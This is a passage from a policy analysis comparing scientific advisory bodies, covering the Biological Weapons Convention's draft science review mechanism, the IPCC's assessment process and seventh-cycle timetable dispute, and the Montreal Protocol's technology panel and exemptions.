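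That last limit failed within thirty months, when reports of AI-designed viruses appeared. Frederico Meyer, the Working Group's chair, cited them in August 2026. The Trieste participants had expected some limits to weaken and wanted a continuous review of AI, perhaps as a standing item on the new body's agenda. The limit's early failure supports that advice better than any argument in their report.

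The Trieste meeting was an easy test of the mechanism. Scientists from countries on bad terms with each other discussed a sensitive subject for two days and informally endorsed a joint report. But they came by invitation, not as government nominees, and a rule kept their remarks anonymous. They also did not try to write recommendations, where disagreement would have had consequences. The small groups raised many of the same points as the online meeting. The organisers took this as a sign of how broad the subject is, but it could also mean that the second stage added little.

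### How the mechanism would work

The design that delegates had before them after August 2026 borrows a good deal from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. It has two permanent bodies, the Review Group and the Reporting Committee, and its work would run in a yearly cycle:

1. The review conference assigns topics, and the parties can approve others between conferences.
2. The Review Group, which is open to experts from all parties, meets in Geneva for four days and makes a first assessment.
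3. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 experts, studies the topics in two meetings of three days each and online as often as it needs to. It prepares findings and advice.
4. The Review Group reports to the parties every year.
5. Before the next review conference, the parties receive a compilation of five years of reports.

Temporary working groups would take on narrow technical questions for a fixed time. The October 2025 draft limited them to 15 members, who could include outside experts. In February 2026 delegates agreed that such a group needs 60 days' notice before it meets, unless its members accept less. Some delegates had worried that 60 days would be too long in an urgent case. The delegates avoided the phrase "emergency meeting" because they would have had to agree on what an emergency is.

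The parties' regular contributions would pay for the Reporting Committee's members to take part. The 2025 draft would also add three staff to the support unit. Guthrie reported in 2025 that the whole package of new measures, including the cooperation mechanism and a working group on verification, might cost two to three times the convention's current budget.

Under the 2025 draft, the mechanism would only advise and would have no authority over policy. Even if every government accepted one of its findings, the convention has no annex to add it to. One way its advice could become rules is through the planned working group on compliance and verification, which would meet for 20 days a year. Mexico proposed letting this group use the mechanism's findings. Delegates discussed the idea in December 2025 without reaching a conclusion, according to CBW Events.

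### Who reads the reports, and when

On 18 August, delegates argued over a draft under which the Reporting Committee would write a report every year "for consideration by the review conference", which meets every five years. British diplomats said that holding five annual reports until the conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice, according to the United Nations transcript *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Panama said that nobody would wait five years to approve cooperation projects, so scientific advice should not be delayed that long either. Germany, France, South Korea and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting.

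Russia answered that Article XII makes the review conference the place for considering new science, and that the article has not changed. Iran wanted a strict reporting order, from the Reporting Committee to the Review Group to the conference. Cuba would not accept a role for the annual Meeting of States Parties. Russia reads Article XII more narrowly than it needs to. The article requires the parties to consider science when they review the convention, but it doesn't forbid them to do so at other times.

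The next day a small group led by Pakistan worked out a compromise, with annual reports through the Review Group and a five-year compilation for the conference. This settles when governments will receive advice but leaves open whether they can act on it before the next review conference, because Meyer had set aside the powers of the annual meeting as too contentious for the August talks.

### The fight over consensus

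Some delegations wanted the experts to adopt their reports by consensus. Others, including Meyer, did not, because they recognised that a scientific judgement differs from a political one. The 2025 draft combined the two approaches by having experts adopt reports by consensus but include any minority views. At an August meeting held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, speakers with experience of other scientific boards said that openly recording dissent is often more useful than forcing agreement (UNIDIR, 2026). Experts who can publish a dissent also have less reason to hold up a report.

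Governments found it harder to compromise on how they themselves would make decisions about the mechanism, such as appointing its members and renewing its mandate. In August they accepted text on both but left open whether to include the words "by consensus". Supporters of the words argue that multilateral work depends on everyone's agreement, while opponents object that consensus gives each state a veto. Some delegates also thought that the Working Group should not tell a future review conference how to make decisions.

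Under the August text, each review conference decides whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. If renewal requires consensus, a single government can end the mechanism by withholding its agreement. In February, delegates had also considered letting the mechanism continue until a conference decided to close it. If closure required consensus, a single government could have kept it running by opposing that decision.

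The need for consensus also slowed the drafting. The negotiators marked text yellow once they had agreed on it informally and green once they had confirmed it in the full meeting. On 18 August Russia declined to confirm several yellow passages, including a plan for up to ten replacement experts, because other delegations would not confirm a different paragraph that they had accepted informally. Russia called this a step-by-step logic, and Meyer told the Russian delegate that he thought Russia was the only delegation following it.

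### Choosing the experts

Everyone accepts that the experts should act in a personal capacity, but governments would nominate them, which causes many of the arguments about selection.

Delegations from Africa, Latin America and elsewhere want the text to promise fair representation for every region. Niger asked to replace "with due reflection of", which it considered a promise to try, with "reflecting", which would require a result. According to the United Nations, Panama argued that regions have different vulnerabilities and that those left out would be disadvantaged. Uganda's delegate said his country has many disease outbreaks and he would be shocked if people discussed them without anyone from Uganda present.

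The United States wanted to delete the references to geography and gender. On 18 August it was the only delegation that would not join a consensus on the language, and it gave no reason. Spain refused to weaken the words "gender balance" any further because it already considered them a concession. The OPCW board manages both kinds of balance informally, which suggests that the mechanism could work without the references. But the board's members already have their seats, while the delegations asking for a guarantee don't yet know whether their experts will get any.

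The negotiators also argued about conflicts of interest. A draft paragraph asked each expert to declare any activity that might affect their impartiality, or appear to. Meyer repeatedly asked whether the parties should blame the expert or the nominating government if an expert lies about owning shares in a biotechnology company. Canada replied that such declarations are routine in science and not meant as a punishment. The United States added that an expert with no conflicts at all might not know enough to be useful, and that governments simply need to know where advice comes from.

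Russia wanted to drop the paragraph, arguing that the nominating government already vouches for the expert and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block someone's work. India suggested making the declarations voluntary, which Panama rejected. Poland's delegate, who had experience of the OPCW, had never seen a state abuse the stricter rule that applies to its board. That is the best evidence anyone offered, and it counts against Russia's concern. However, the OPCW's Director-General chooses the board's members, and the BWC has no equivalent official.

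Under one plan, the mechanism's chair would draw up a list of Reporting Committee members, and the review conference would adopt it as a package. But if only a review conference can create the mechanism, the mechanism would have no chair beforehand to draw up the first list. Guthrie concluded that the parties would need a one-off arrangement for the first appointments.

### The link to the cooperation mechanism

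The science mechanism is tied to the cooperation mechanism, which was also promised in 2022. Article X of the convention commits the parties to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and many developing countries feel that richer ones have neglected it. Some delegates insist so strongly on equal prominence for the two mechanisms that negotiators reordered paragraphs to make the two decisions mirror each other. Iran argues that the Working Group should treat all parts of its mandate equally.

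This makes the science body wait for the harder negotiation over cooperation. Delegates already considered the science body the more mature of the two proposals in 2024, according to CBW Events. The cooperation talks involve export controls and sanctions, which the parties have argued over for decades. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the final say because a shipment could end up in a weapons programme.

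In August India and Norway led consultations on a compromise text. Delegates spent part of one session debating whether to say that countries face "obstacles" to cooperation, which Cuba and Belarus preferred, or "challenges", which Australia preferred. The United States then proposed a line in favour of national export controls, and Belarus asked who would judge such measures. India's delegate said neither side would give way because no delegation wants to concede a point before it knows what it will get elsewhere in the text (United Nations, 2026).

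Delegations also disagreed over who could donate to the cooperation fund, which would rely on voluntary contributions. The United States objected to accepting money from anyone other than the parties to the convention, which would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands said it probably wouldn't contribute if the EU could not. All the other delegations that spoke on this wanted a wider pool of donors.

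### What remained undecided on 6 December

At the start of the February session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 60 per cent of the text. They reached 75 per cent by the end of that week and 93.5 per cent by 21 August. These figures measure the amount of text, so the dispute over the words "by consensus" hardly affects them. The agreement was also provisional. Meyer reminded delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" and predicted that delegations would reopen green text in December.

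The Working Group's last session was set for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. After the August session, delegates still had to settle:

- whether decisions about the mechanism require consensus;
- what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide between review conferences;
- how to word regional and gender balance among the experts;
- what the cooperation text should contain on sanctions and export controls, and who may pay into the fund.

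The Working Group can only recommend the mechanism to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, which would have to adopt it, so even a complete agreement that week would not create it. The parties were to choose the conference's dates at their annual meeting on 14 to 16 December.

Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the whole process could collapse and return the parties to where they were in 2021. Guthrie reported that some delegates were already wondering whether the work could be done elsewhere. He thought the obvious candidate was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could include scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so the parties would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation one.

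## The IPCC's assessment cycle and its use in climate rules

Climate negotiators have had a scientific body, the IPCC, since before their treaty existed, while biological weapons negotiators are still deciding whether to have one. The IPCC has completed six full assessments, and governments that agree on little else in climate policy have approved the summaries of all six. But each assessment takes years, and very few of the findings have become binding rules for countries.

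A full assessment has four parts. Three are working group reports, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions). The fourth is a synthesis report that combines them. The panel also publishes methodology reports, which explain how countries should calculate their emissions, and special reports on single topics.

### The 2021 physical science report

The panel's sixth cycle opened in October 2015. Experts drew up an outline of the physical science report in 2017, a stage known as scoping, and governments approved it that September. The outline lists chapters and topics, so governments settle what the report will cover before writing begins.

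Governments and observer organisations had until 27 October 2017 to nominate authors. The elected scientists who lead the working groups chose the teams at the end of January 2018. The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries. Of these, 31 coordinated chapters, 167 were lead authors and 36 were review editors, who checked that the authors took proper account of reviewers' comments. About two-fifths of the 234 came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63 per cent were new to the panel's work.

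The authors wrote three drafts, each for a different set of reviewers. The IPCC counted the comments:

| Draft | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final | Governments | 3,158 |

The review received a total of 78,007 comments from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the panel's member governments.

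The authors could use only research available by 31 January 2021. According to the IPCC, they drew on more than 14,000 publications. The full report was about 3,000 pages long. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes how government delegates then spent two weeks agreeing on the short summary for policymakers, remotely for the first time. The panel published the report on 9 August 2021, almost four years after governments had approved the outline.

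How soon the IPCC assesses a paper depends heavily on its publication date. A paper published in January 2021 was included in an assessment released about six months later. One published in February missed the deadline and faces a wait of more than seven years, because the next physical science report will not appear before April 2028 on any timetable now under discussion. A special report can shorten the wait, but only for research on its own topic.

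### Confidence and likelihood

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that AI researchers borrow from the IPCC. It describes how IPCC authors argue toward agreement over repeated meetings. The authors don't vote on findings, and where they can't agree, they express the remaining uncertainty in standard terms.

There are two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it points the same way. Likelihood is a probability, which authors give only when the evidence is strong enough to support a number. Its main terms are:

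| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 report uses both scales for one of its most important findings, the estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate was 3°C. The report gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence, and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. "Likely" means at least a two-thirds chance that the true value is in the range, and "very likely" means at least a nine-tenths chance. The report gave high confidence to the lower end of the wider range but only medium confidence to the upper end. A government planning for bad outcomes needs to know that a value above 5°C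 is less firmly ruled out than one below 2°C.

Fixed terms also let readers compare one assessment with the next. The 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, twice as wide as the 2021 range, and gave no best estimate. The wording on the causes of warming became firmer over time. The 2007 report called it very likely that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. The 2013 report called it extremely likely, meaning at least 95 per cent, that human influence was the dominant cause. The 2021 report gave no probability and called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

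### Governments approve every line

The summary is the only part that government delegates approve sentence by sentence, and each sentence needs consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Difficult passages go to smaller groups, which the panel calls contact groups or huddles. Governments accept the full report as a whole and don't edit it.

This effort makes it harder for governments to disown the science later. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't plausibly dismiss it at a climate conference as foreign propaganda or bad science. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors pushed back on countries' arguments at workshops for a global review of climate action in 2023. They could cite text that the same countries had approved.

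Approval has not always had that effect. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, though the United States said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at the annual climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The parties eventually welcomed its "timely completion" instead. Line-by-line approval cannot prevent this kind of refusal, because governments can decline to treat an agreed text as a reason to act without showing that any sentence in it is wrong.

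Critics complain most about how governments change the text. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes the session on the 2023 synthesis report, which ran two days over. Finland suggested naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia resisted. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove a central finding on how fast emissions must fall, but was willing to leave the numbers in a chart.

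In Berlin in 2014, governments cut charts showing emissions by country income group from the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead one of the chapters, complained in an open letter that delegates had insisted on changes for political rather than scientific reasons. The charts remained in the longer documents, which limits the damage to the science, but many officials read only the summary.

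Long sessions also exclude small delegations. When a panel meeting in Hangzhou, China, overran in early 2025, many of the smallest delegations had left before the final decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Most of those that left were from small island states and the least developed countries.

Some governments now want to extend line-by-line approval to documents that have never required it. At the panel's March 2026 session in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded that the panel delete an annex about a scientific workshop on tipping points. The annex was part of a progress report, and the panel's legal officer confirmed that this report was not an IPCC product and implied no endorsement. The Saudi delegation argued that annexing the workshop's proceedings would require line-by-line approval, according to the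 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The chair, Jim Skea, refused to delete the annex and moved on without the panel taking note of the progress report.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The panel's best-known mistake was in a chapter, which governments don't check line by line. In the 2007 report on impacts, the authors wrote that if melting continued at the current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". Glaciers that size could not melt so quickly. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not properly addressed their comments. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, nearly three years after publication.

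The mistake didn't affect the summary or any main conclusion of the assessment, but it showed that a source can go unchecked despite thousands of comments and a formal vocabulary for uncertainty.

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council later became part of the InterAcademy Partnership, which ran the Trieste trial for the biological weapons mechanism. The council's reviewers judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that management between sessions was weak, that the IPCC had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and that some authors had expressed high confidence based on little evidence. They also wanted review editors to make sure that authors answered the most important comments.

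Governments adopted many of the recommendations. They set up an executive committee to handle urgent business between sessions and agreed on a conflict-of-interest policy. In May 2011 they adopted a protocol for dealing with suspected errors. The IPCC gives an address on its report pages where anyone can report a suspected error by chapter, page and line.

The conflict-of-interest rules seem to cause little trouble. The panel's elected leaders update their declarations, and a committee that checked the 2025 forms found no conflicts. The IPCC's experience offers no obvious support for Russia's fear, raised in the biological weapons talks, that such declarations would be used against individual scientists. The executive committee is more contentious. In March 2026 India complained that the committee had disregarded Indian proposals on the timetable for the next assessment.

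### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The panel has been debating that timetable since January 2024. By March 2026, governments had failed at five consecutive sessions to agree when to publish the seventh assessment's three working group reports. In earlier cycles, settling the dates took between seven months and just under two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still has no timetable more than three years later.

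The argument is about the global stocktake, in which the parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years. The results are meant to inform countries' next national climate targets. When the first stocktake ended, the parties invited the IPCC to consider how to align its work with later ones, though the IPCC has no legal duty to do so. The second stocktake ends at the climate conference of November 2028.

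Small island states, many developed countries and many of the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Vanuatu said a delay would leave countries without important scientific information before key meetings. The Netherlands argued that reports published after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. Supporters also deny that the schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth, and Luxembourg said the fifth was the fairer comparison because the pandemic had delayed the sixth.

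India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have spoken most often for a slower schedule, and China, South Africa and Algeria have also opposed the faster one. They say that governments with few staff can't review several long drafts back to back. A later cut-off date would also help researchers in poorer countries, who find it harder to publish in journals. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser" at the October 2025 session in Lima, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). Saudi Arabia added that the panel serves a wider purpose than the stocktake and should not compress its work to fit another body's schedule.

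Few governments reviewed the 2021 report, which gives the capacity argument some support. But small island states have even fewer staff, and most of those that spoke wanted the faster schedule. Lindsey Fielder-Cook of the Quaker UN Office, who observed the Lima talks, thought the countries seeking a slower schedule had some genuine concerns but were also using practical ones as cover for "what the countries do not say publicly". Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said that much the same group had slowed talks on cutting emissions elsewhere in the UN. Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate comments on inclusion. That seems right, and it makes the dispute hard to settle, because a concession on review periods would satisfy only the countries whose objections are really about review time.

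India's argument about timing is stronger. Stocktakes come every five years, while the sixth assessment took more than seven. India said that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, no working group report from the eighth could be ready for the 2033 stocktake. The panel had noticed this mismatch by 2017. It considered cutting the cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports for the stocktake. Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that a task group could not choose between these options.

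The sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, at least narrowed the choice to four timetables:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Ready before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

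The date of the first report hardly changes, but the mitigation report shifts by ten months. Even the fast options would give the stocktake less than their supporters want. Its technical phase ends in June 2028, and two of the three reports would arrive after that, in time only for the final political negotiations. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that a meaningful discussion would need the reports by the start of the information-gathering phase, which was due to open in November 2026.

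Skea suspended the October session without a decision on the timetable or the budget. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, he had warned that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments agreed on dates before the end of 2026. The panel met again online from 1 December and postponed the decision on the timetable to its March 2027 meeting in Singapore. That is after Skea's deadline, so the countries that wanted all three reports before the stocktake probably won't get them in time, although the panel has not formally decided against them.

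The authors have kept writing in the meantime. Governments have approved their work one year at a time, and all three working groups held their first joint meeting in Paris in December 2025, as the IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) records. Skea said in the spring that the dispute had not yet delayed the science, but that the competing timetables would start to diverge during 2027.

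### Money and the American withdrawal

Without a budget for 2027, the panel's staff could not have spent the money they had on meetings or daily work. The December session prevented this but agreed only a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the outcome. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue under very difficult conditions.

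More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make an online meeting hard to attend. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. That is a problem for any scientific body that hopes to work faster by meeting online.

The United States has historically provided 30 per cent of the direct contributions to the panel's trust fund. It gave nothing in the first half of 2025, and in February that year it missed a session for the first time. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC. Some American scientists have stayed involved. Kate Calvin, formerly NASA's chief scientist, was still co-chairing the mitigation group in March 2026.

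At the Bangkok session, the panel's staff projected that at current rates the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, when the authors are supposed to be finishing their reports. South Korea promised to double its contribution for the year, and Sweden promised to increase its own by 150 per cent. Contributions are voluntary, so the panel can only ask for money to replace the American share.

### From a finding to a negotiated text

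The parties requested the special report on 1.5°C in December 2015, in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, and governments approved it 34 months later, in October 2018. The report found that to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

The parties recognised those figures in a formal decision in Glasgow in November 2021, three years after the dispute in Katowice. Even then, no country had a legal duty to cut its own emissions by 45 per cent.

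The parties acted much faster in the first global stocktake. The panel finished its sixth assessment in March 2023 with the synthesis report, which the IPCC (2025) describes as direct scientific input to the stocktake. The parties adopted the result in Dubai that December. It took them only nine months largely because the meeting was already scheduled. They recognised that emissions must fall 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030 and called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels. Countries' national targets for 2035 were then due in 2025.

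The findings went no further than that because the Paris Agreement contains no list of emission limits for each country that they could change. Every party must have a national target but chooses the number itself. A finding that the world must cut emissions by 43 per cent also doesn't determine how much of the cut should fall on India and how much on Germany. That depends on views about fairness, wealth and past emissions, which no assessment can settle. The ozone treaty limits named chemicals, so its parties can act on a finding far more directly.

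Scientific reports can make it politically harder for governments to set weak targets. Goldberg expects that IPCC reports published before the 2028 stocktake would put countries under much more pressure to send an ambitious message, but he doesn't think they would change the interests behind each country's position. If the IPCC's reports come late, governments can still use others, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the gap between targets and actual emissions. Hare worries that going without the IPCC's reports would make room for "so-called science".

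### Warming values, where findings do become rules

Countries report their emissions of several greenhouse gases as a single total, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of the gas with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide, usually over 100 years. The IPCC updates these values as the science improves, and the parties to the climate treaties decide which set everyone must use.

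The value for methane was 21 in the 1995 assessment, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. A country that emits a million tonnes of methane would therefore have reported 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the 1995 value and 28 million under the 2013 value.

| Values from | Published | Parties decide | Required use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth assessment | February 2007 | December 2011 | Developed countries' reports from 2015 |
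| Fifth assessment | September 2013 | December 2018 | First reports under the Paris Agreement, due by the end of 2024 |

The parties required the fourth assessment's values about eight years after publication, and the fifth's after more than eleven. They skipped the third assessment's value of 23. Nobody seriously disputed the numbers during those years, and most of the delay came from waiting for the parties to revise their reporting rules and then for the next round of reports to begin.

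Some of the delay in adopting the IPCC's revised values was deliberate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a revised global warming potential could apply only to targets that countries adopted after the revision. Otherwise, a country could have met its target under one value for methane and missed it under the next with the same emissions. Frequent updates would have made emissions totals more accurate but the targets less fair, and the parties preferred stable targets.

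The panel's methods for calculating emissions entered climate rules in a similar way. Governments approved the current guidelines in 2006. Developed countries had to use them from 2015, and the Paris rules extended the requirement to all parties for the reports due by the end of 2024, 18 years after approval.

The IPCC revised the warming values again in 2021, with separate figures for methane from fossil fuels (29.8) and from other sources (27). Under the 2018 decision, newer values replace the 2013 ones only if the parties agree to the change.

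## The Montreal Protocol's panels and its adjustment procedure

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have moved much faster than climate negotiators, who took more than eleven years to make countries use the IPCC's 2013 warming values. In June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, instead of only halving them, as the original treaty required. The new limits bound every party a little over eight months later, because the treaty has a procedure for tightening limits without ratification. The parties also get yearly advice on substitutes from a panel that includes people from the industries concerned.

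### Three panels

Three panels of experts help the parties with the assessments that Article 6 requires at least every four years. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, covers the state of the ozone layer and its links with climate. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. Its members work mainly on how light affects living things and drives chemical reactions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies possible replacements for the controlled chemicals and their costs. TEAP began as two panels, which merged in 1990, according to the *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the Ozone Secretariat's guide for new delegates. The Secretariat is the UN office that serves the treaty.

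The science panel works on a tighter schedule than the IPCC. For its 2026 assessment, authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. The executive summary was due in September and the full report on 31 December, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. A paper accepted in late May could reach governments in about four months, in time for the parties' annual meeting in November. The IPCC's 2021 report took longer, partly because governments had to approve its summary. Ozone scientists settle the wording of their summary without government approval. They did so this year at a five-day meeting in Geneva in July, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

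The parties can also give the panels extra tasks between the four-yearly assessments. Most of these tasks go to TEAP, because once the parties accepted that CFCs destroy ozone, they argued mostly about what users could do without and how soon.

### How the technology panel works

TEAP has 18 to 22 members, including two or three co-chairs. Under it are five technical options committees of about 20 people each. They deal with:

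- foams;
- fire suppression;
- methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil;
- medical and chemical uses;
- refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps.

Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the parties appoint them at their annual meeting for up to four years at a time. The committees' co-chairs choose the other committee members after consulting TEAP. About half of all members should come from developing countries. Members serve as volunteers and cannot currently represent a government.

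Experts write the reports by consensus but must include minority views, the same compromise that negotiators have drafted for the biological weapons mechanism. TEAP can add comments to a committee's report but can't rewrite it, and it needs the agreement of the committee's co-chairs to correct errors. Governments get the report after that, so they can't negotiate its wording, though they can ignore its findings. The drawback is some secrecy. Observers may not attend meetings, and outsiders see no drafts, though anyone may submit information beforehand or comment on a published report.

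Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties last revised in 2012, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It may say that a substitute exists for a given use, what it costs and how soon factories could switch, but not that the parties should therefore ban the old chemical. Its experts come close to recommending policy when they write, politely, that parties "may wish to consider" something.

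TEAP publishes a progress report each May, a working group of all the parties discusses it in the summer, and the parties meet to make decisions in the autumn. A proposal that misses one meeting usually waits a year, whereas under the weapons treaties it might wait five.

TEAP sets up a task force for a question that the committees can't handle alone, normally for no more than a year. In November 2025 the parties wanted to know how much money the Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. The fund pays for developing countries to move away from controlled chemicals. In May 2026 a task force estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion, according to a note the Ozone Secretariat (2026) prepared for the working group. The range was wide because the task force used several scenarios with different costs per tonne of chemical avoided and different speeds of spending. In July the governments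 gave the task force a list of further analyses to do before the autumn.

On 7 November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is little more than half of the task force's lowest estimate in May. So quick advice didn't ensure that governments followed it, at least on their own contributions.

The parties also try not to ask for the same work repeatedly. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/15*, they replaced several older schedules and told TEAP to repeat certain reviews only if "new compelling information" appeared. For chemicals outside the treaty, TEAP should report any previously unreported substance that companies are likely to produce in substantial amounts. It can therefore warn about a new chemical without waiting for a government to ask. The chemical weapons board could do this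 too, but TEAP's report goes to a meeting that takes decisions every year.

### An exemption, from request to decision

A phase-out date rarely ends every use of a chemical. If no substitute works for a particular purpose, a country can ask the parties to let it make or import a fixed amount for that use. Canada has banned the manufacture and import of methyl bromide since January 2005, with exceptions for such "critical uses", for emergencies and for treating goods in trade, according to the Government of Canada (2024). One critical use was on Prince Edward Island, where nurseries fumigated the soil for strawberry runners, the young plants that fruit growers buy.

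Canada's last request went through these steps:

1. Early in 2024 Canada nominated the use for 2025. A nomination has to give the amount wanted and explain why the alternatives won't do.
2. The methyl bromide committee examined it and published its view in TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) in May.
3. Governments discussed the interim view at their summer working group, and Canada had a chance to send more information before the committee made a final recommendation.
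4. At the annual meeting that autumn, the parties permitted the use for 2025, up to a fixed quantity and subject to conditions.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted that Canada considers existing stocks when it licenses the gas, and that it had promised not to ask again for 2026. The amounts were small by then. A decade earlier, the parties had allowed the island's growers 5.261 tonnes for 2015.

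Here the committee does make a recommendation, because it applies criteria the parties have already set. A critical use must have no technically and economically feasible alternative, and the country must be trying to find one and to limit emissions in the meantime. The committee assesses the technical question of whether a Canadian nursery meets these criteria, but does not address the political question of whether they are too generous.

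An exemption normally lasts only a year, so a country has to defend its case repeatedly, which puts steady pressure on users. Russia's space industry relied on CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent long after most other users had given it up. Russia applied under a separate rule for "essential uses", those needed for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. The parties allowed it 100 tonnes for 2012, 95 for 2013, 85 for 2014 and 75 for 2015. The 2015 amount was all that Russia had requested, and the parties approved it in November 2014 after TEAP's chemicals committee found that the request met the criteria.

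The next big request may come from aviation. Aircraft carry halon 1301 to put out fires in cargo holds, and since new production for this purpose has stopped, airlines depend on recycled stock. In 2026 an expert group that included a member of TEAP's fire suppression committee estimated that aircraft in service hold about 2,300 tonnes and that new aircraft would need another 175 tonnes a year on average. The committee separately ran 20 scenarios and concluded that the world's remaining stock would most likely run out between 2031 and 2039.

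The committee also noticed a flaw in the exemption process. Each country is supposed to request what it needs, but individual countries may no longer be able to work out their yearly needs for civil aviation. The committee suggested that the parties "may wish to consider" changing the process. It made this suggestion at least five years before the likely shortage, early enough for several annual meetings to act on it.

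### Experts with something to sell

Many of TEAP's experts work for, or advise, companies that make or use the chemicals. The argument for including them is that often only the companies have tested whether a new refrigerant will ruin a compressor's seals, or worked out what it costs to convert a foam factory, and they have little reason to publish the results. The OPCW's board had a similar problem with Novichok agents. TEAP gets round the problem by including the people who did the tests. Its committees can also include competitors, so when one company claims its product is irreplaceable, another that has replaced it may be there to disagree.

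Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these technical assessments much of the credit for the repeated tightening of the treaty. While judging what was feasible, experts from industry exchanged ideas that made further cuts feasible.

The objection is that the same people can gain or lose a lot from what the panel reports. A company with a stockpile of the old chemical profits from delay, while one with a patent on a substitute profits from an early ban and may prefer that nobody look closely at cheaper rivals. HFCs show why this matters. Chemical companies developed them to replace CFCs, and they do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the parties had to start limiting them too. This doesn't prove that TEAP's members gave biased advice, but a panel of people who sell substitutes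 could easily be better at judging whether a substitute works than whether it is a good idea.

The parties answered this objection with disclosure, not exclusion. Under the rules that they adopted in 2012:

- every member must declare potential conflicts each year, and any important change within 30 days;
- declarations cover patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and research grants, including some held by a partner or dependant, as well as advice to governments and whoever pays for the member's participation;
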